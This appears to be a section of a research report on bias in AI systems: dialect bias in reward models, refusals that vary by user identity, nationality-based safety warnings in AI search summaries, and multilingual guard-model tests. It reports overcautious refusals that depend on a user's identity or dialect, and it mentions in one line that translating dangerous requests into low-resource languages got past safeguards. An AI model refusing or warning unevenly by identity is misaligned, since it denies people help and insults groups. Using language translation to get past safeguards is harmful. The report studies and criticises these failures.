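Models can also express prejudice in a friendly tone. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models writing in the dialect used too little of its grammar and repeated stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, though the text was very positive. A test that measured only how positive the text was would have rated the models more favourably than the human writers.

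### Dialect bias in reward models

Hofmann and colleagues tested only finished models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 publicly available reward models to examine the second stage of training directly. They started with 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a program to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. The program applied ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation as people spell it online. Speakers of the dialect had checked these rules in earlier work, rating the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

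All 17 reward models became worse at picking the better answer. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. Mire and colleagues think this is partly because the preference data contain little of the dialect.

The reward models also gave the translated answers lower scores than the originals. This could reflect either bias against the dialect or a penalty for clumsy translation. The researchers therefore tested the models on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. Six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test shows which explanation is right. The loss of accuracy is better supported, although it also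 depends on the program's translations.

When the prompt was in the dialect, every reward model gave higher scores to answers in standard English than to answers in the dialect. A language model trained on such scores would learn to answer in standard English. One common method gives each possible answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β controls how far training can move the model from where it started. Suppose a model would answer a dialect speaker in the dialect 20% of the time, so the odds are 1 to 4. If answers in standard English score one point higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds in their favour by e², or about 7.4. The model then answers in the dialect only about 3% of the time. A modest preference in the reward model has nearly eliminated one kind of answer.

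Users may not mind this particular change. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The lower accuracy is harder to excuse, because when a reward model scores the worse of two answers higher, training makes that answer more likely. This would happen more often to people who write in the dialect. Mire and colleagues did not train a language model with these scores, so the size of the effect on real users is unknown.

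### Refusals and warnings

Some of the reward models' mistakes concerned safety. When the researchers asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one model gave the higher score to a refusal. In the dialect version, it gave the higher score to an answer that gave out a PIN. When the question was where to have a sick dog put down, another model scored a sympathetic answer that recommended a vet above a flat refusal if the answers were in standard English, but scored the refusal higher if they were in the dialect. The question was the same both times, so the change came from the wording of the answers, not from any clue about who was asking. These are selected examples, so they can't show whether dialect speakers get more refusals overall.

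In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra wrote biographies for invented users and sent GPT-3.5 the same requests from each one. The model refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. This shows that refusals can depend on the user, though the size of the effect may differ in the models that have since replaced GPT-3.5.

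A user's language can matter even more than their identity. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes two earlier studies. In one, translating dangerous requests from English into languages with little training data raised the share that got past a model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. In the other, harmful answers were about three times as likely in such languages as in widely used ones, even when the user wasn't trying to get around the safeguards. Too few refusals can also hurt people who use these languages, because a model may give them dangerous advice that it would withhold from an English speaker.

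In August 2026 a French comedian known as Alicia C'est Tout found a case in which the person at a disadvantage was the one described in the prompt, not the user. She typed "I am alone with an Italian" into Google in French, and the AI summary told her to enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she changed "Italian" to "Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave her police emergency numbers. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans*, tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three gave kinder answers about the Western nationalities tested than about several African ones, and all three presented Gypsies ("gitans") as dangerous.

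Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported that the accusations spread through the French media. Google had already corrected its search answers by August 25, according to Fraga's *Google corrige busca com IA* (2026). In November, The Brussels Times' *Is AI racist?* (2026) mentioned the same behaviour when the companion was Algerian or Lebanese, but described no new test.

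Offering a police number more readily to a woman alone with an Algerian than to a woman alone with an Italian makes sense only if the model treats nationality as evidence of danger. A cautious developer might want the model to offer the number readily because it does little harm to someone who doesn't need it and could save someone who does, but that reason applies equally to both women. The difference insults the Algerian companion, who probably never sees the answer and can't object to it, and leaves a woman whose Italian companion is dangerous with weaker advice.

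The examples don't show where the difference came from. News stories and online comments may often mention Algerians in connection with crime, which would affect the first stage of training. Preference training may also have rewarded warnings, so that a weak association from the web was enough to trigger one. A few searches also don't show how often this happens, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Developers could measure it by changing only the nationality and repeating each prompt many times. This test is about as easy as swapping names in a job application, so companies may fix this bias sooner than the bias against dialects.

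### Moderators that can read the context

Moderation companies have reasons to try language models despite these problems. Sap and colleagues showed that older classifiers also tend to rate African American English as more offensive, and Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found the same pattern in the scores of toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. Such classifiers process only the text, whereas companies can also give a language model the website's rules and information about who is speaking to whom.

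In a 2026 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Thomas Davidson, who led the 2019 comparison of five collections of tweets, tested whether models use such information. He gave them a policy on hate speech and simulated posts in which he varied the slurs, the author's apparent identity and other details. He then compared their decisions with those of people who had judged the same kinds of post. The larger models responded to context much as the people did. Smaller models were more likely to react to particular words or to the author's identity in ways that people didn't.

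This is good evidence that a capable model doesn't have to treat every slur as abuse. It also helps explain Chance and Chang's poor results with reclaimed slurs, since their models judged posts without knowing who wrote them. However, a model that agrees with the public can still be unfair, because the public may misjudge a minority's speech. Real platforms also often lack the details about the author that Davidson supplied.

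### Five systems in eleven languages

Much of the evidence so far concerns English. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems in eleven languages: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are language models that check what people ask a chatbot or what it answers. The guard models were PolyGuard and two versions of Qwen3Guard, one small and one large.

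Sabadin and colleagues took their test cases from HateCheck and its multilingual successor. They used about 140 hateful statements in each language that contained no slurs or swearing, and around 900 harmless ones that resembled hate, such as posts quoting an insult to condemn it. They measured how often a system scored a hateful case higher than a harmless one. Guessing would give a result of 0.50, and a perfect system would get 1. For comparison, they calculated how well individual native speakers had told the same cases apart when labelling them.

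| | Small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Of the 55 combinations of system and language, 51 fell reliably short of the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. People disagreed about these cases, so the three exceptions reflect a low standard rather than systems that were especially good at French.

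In nine of the languages, the larger guard models did much better than the small one, averaging 0.81 instead of 0.65. In Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, they hardly improved and stayed close to guessing, even though PolyGuard's developers had included both languages in its training. The gap between languages was therefore wider for the larger models than for the small one.

Judged by false positives alone, the large Qwen3Guard worked best for Hindi speakers. It wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi cases, fewer than in any other language, but it also missed 77% of the hateful ones, compared with 9% in English. In Arabic, PolyGuard wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless cases, more than in any other language, and still missed 16% of the hateful ones, more than in any language except Hindi.

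Chance alone would produce some gap between the best and worst languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each would still show an average gap of 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in such rankings, but chance can't explain the gap between 9% and 77%.

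Two of the three researchers, Sabadin and Harding, work for Tuteliq, a company that builds online safety systems and could benefit if existing filters look inadequate. The test cases are public and the models are open, so others can check the results. The paper argues more broadly that filters should look for harmful behaviour, such as asking a child to keep a secret, instead of harmful words, but the experiment doesn't test any system that works this way. Like Chance and Chang's test of WildGuard, it tests guard models on a task they weren't designed for.

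### Opposite errors on Arabic comments

Systems with similar overall scores can also make different mistakes. In November 2026, Bazaid and Zubiaga used Arabic YouTube comments to compare how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller Arabic models, which they had trained on the comments, detected sexism. The models got fairly similar scores on macro-F1, which averages how well a system identifies sexist and non-sexist comments. But GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments about gender, including religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about the roles of men and women. The smaller models missed sexism that was implied, told women how to behave or sounded like praise.

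In a hypothetical test on 500 sexist and 500 harmless comments, one model misses 50 of the sexist comments and wrongly flags 150 of the harmless ones. Another misses 150 and wrongly flags 50. Both have a macro-F1 of 0.80, but the first removes three times as many harmless comments, and the second leaves up three times as many sexist ones. A platform that compared only the scores would have no reason to prefer either model, although its choice would determine whether the mistakes mostly affect religious commenters or the women they discuss.

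Giving GPT-5.6 Terra the annotators' definition of sexism reduced the excess flags but didn't eliminate them. Four language models built specifically for Arabic also flagged too much and scored lower than the smaller trained models, so a developer can't assume that a model made for a language will match its speakers' judgement. Results were worse for Egyptian Arabic than for Saudi or Moroccan, and the researchers could only partly explain why.

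Whether a model flags too many comments depends on the annotators' labels. Two men and one woman, aged 20 to 31, labeled the comments in each dialect, and the majority decided. The two men could therefore outvote the woman, so some of the comments that GPT-5.6 Terra "wrongly" flagged may be ones she considered sexist.
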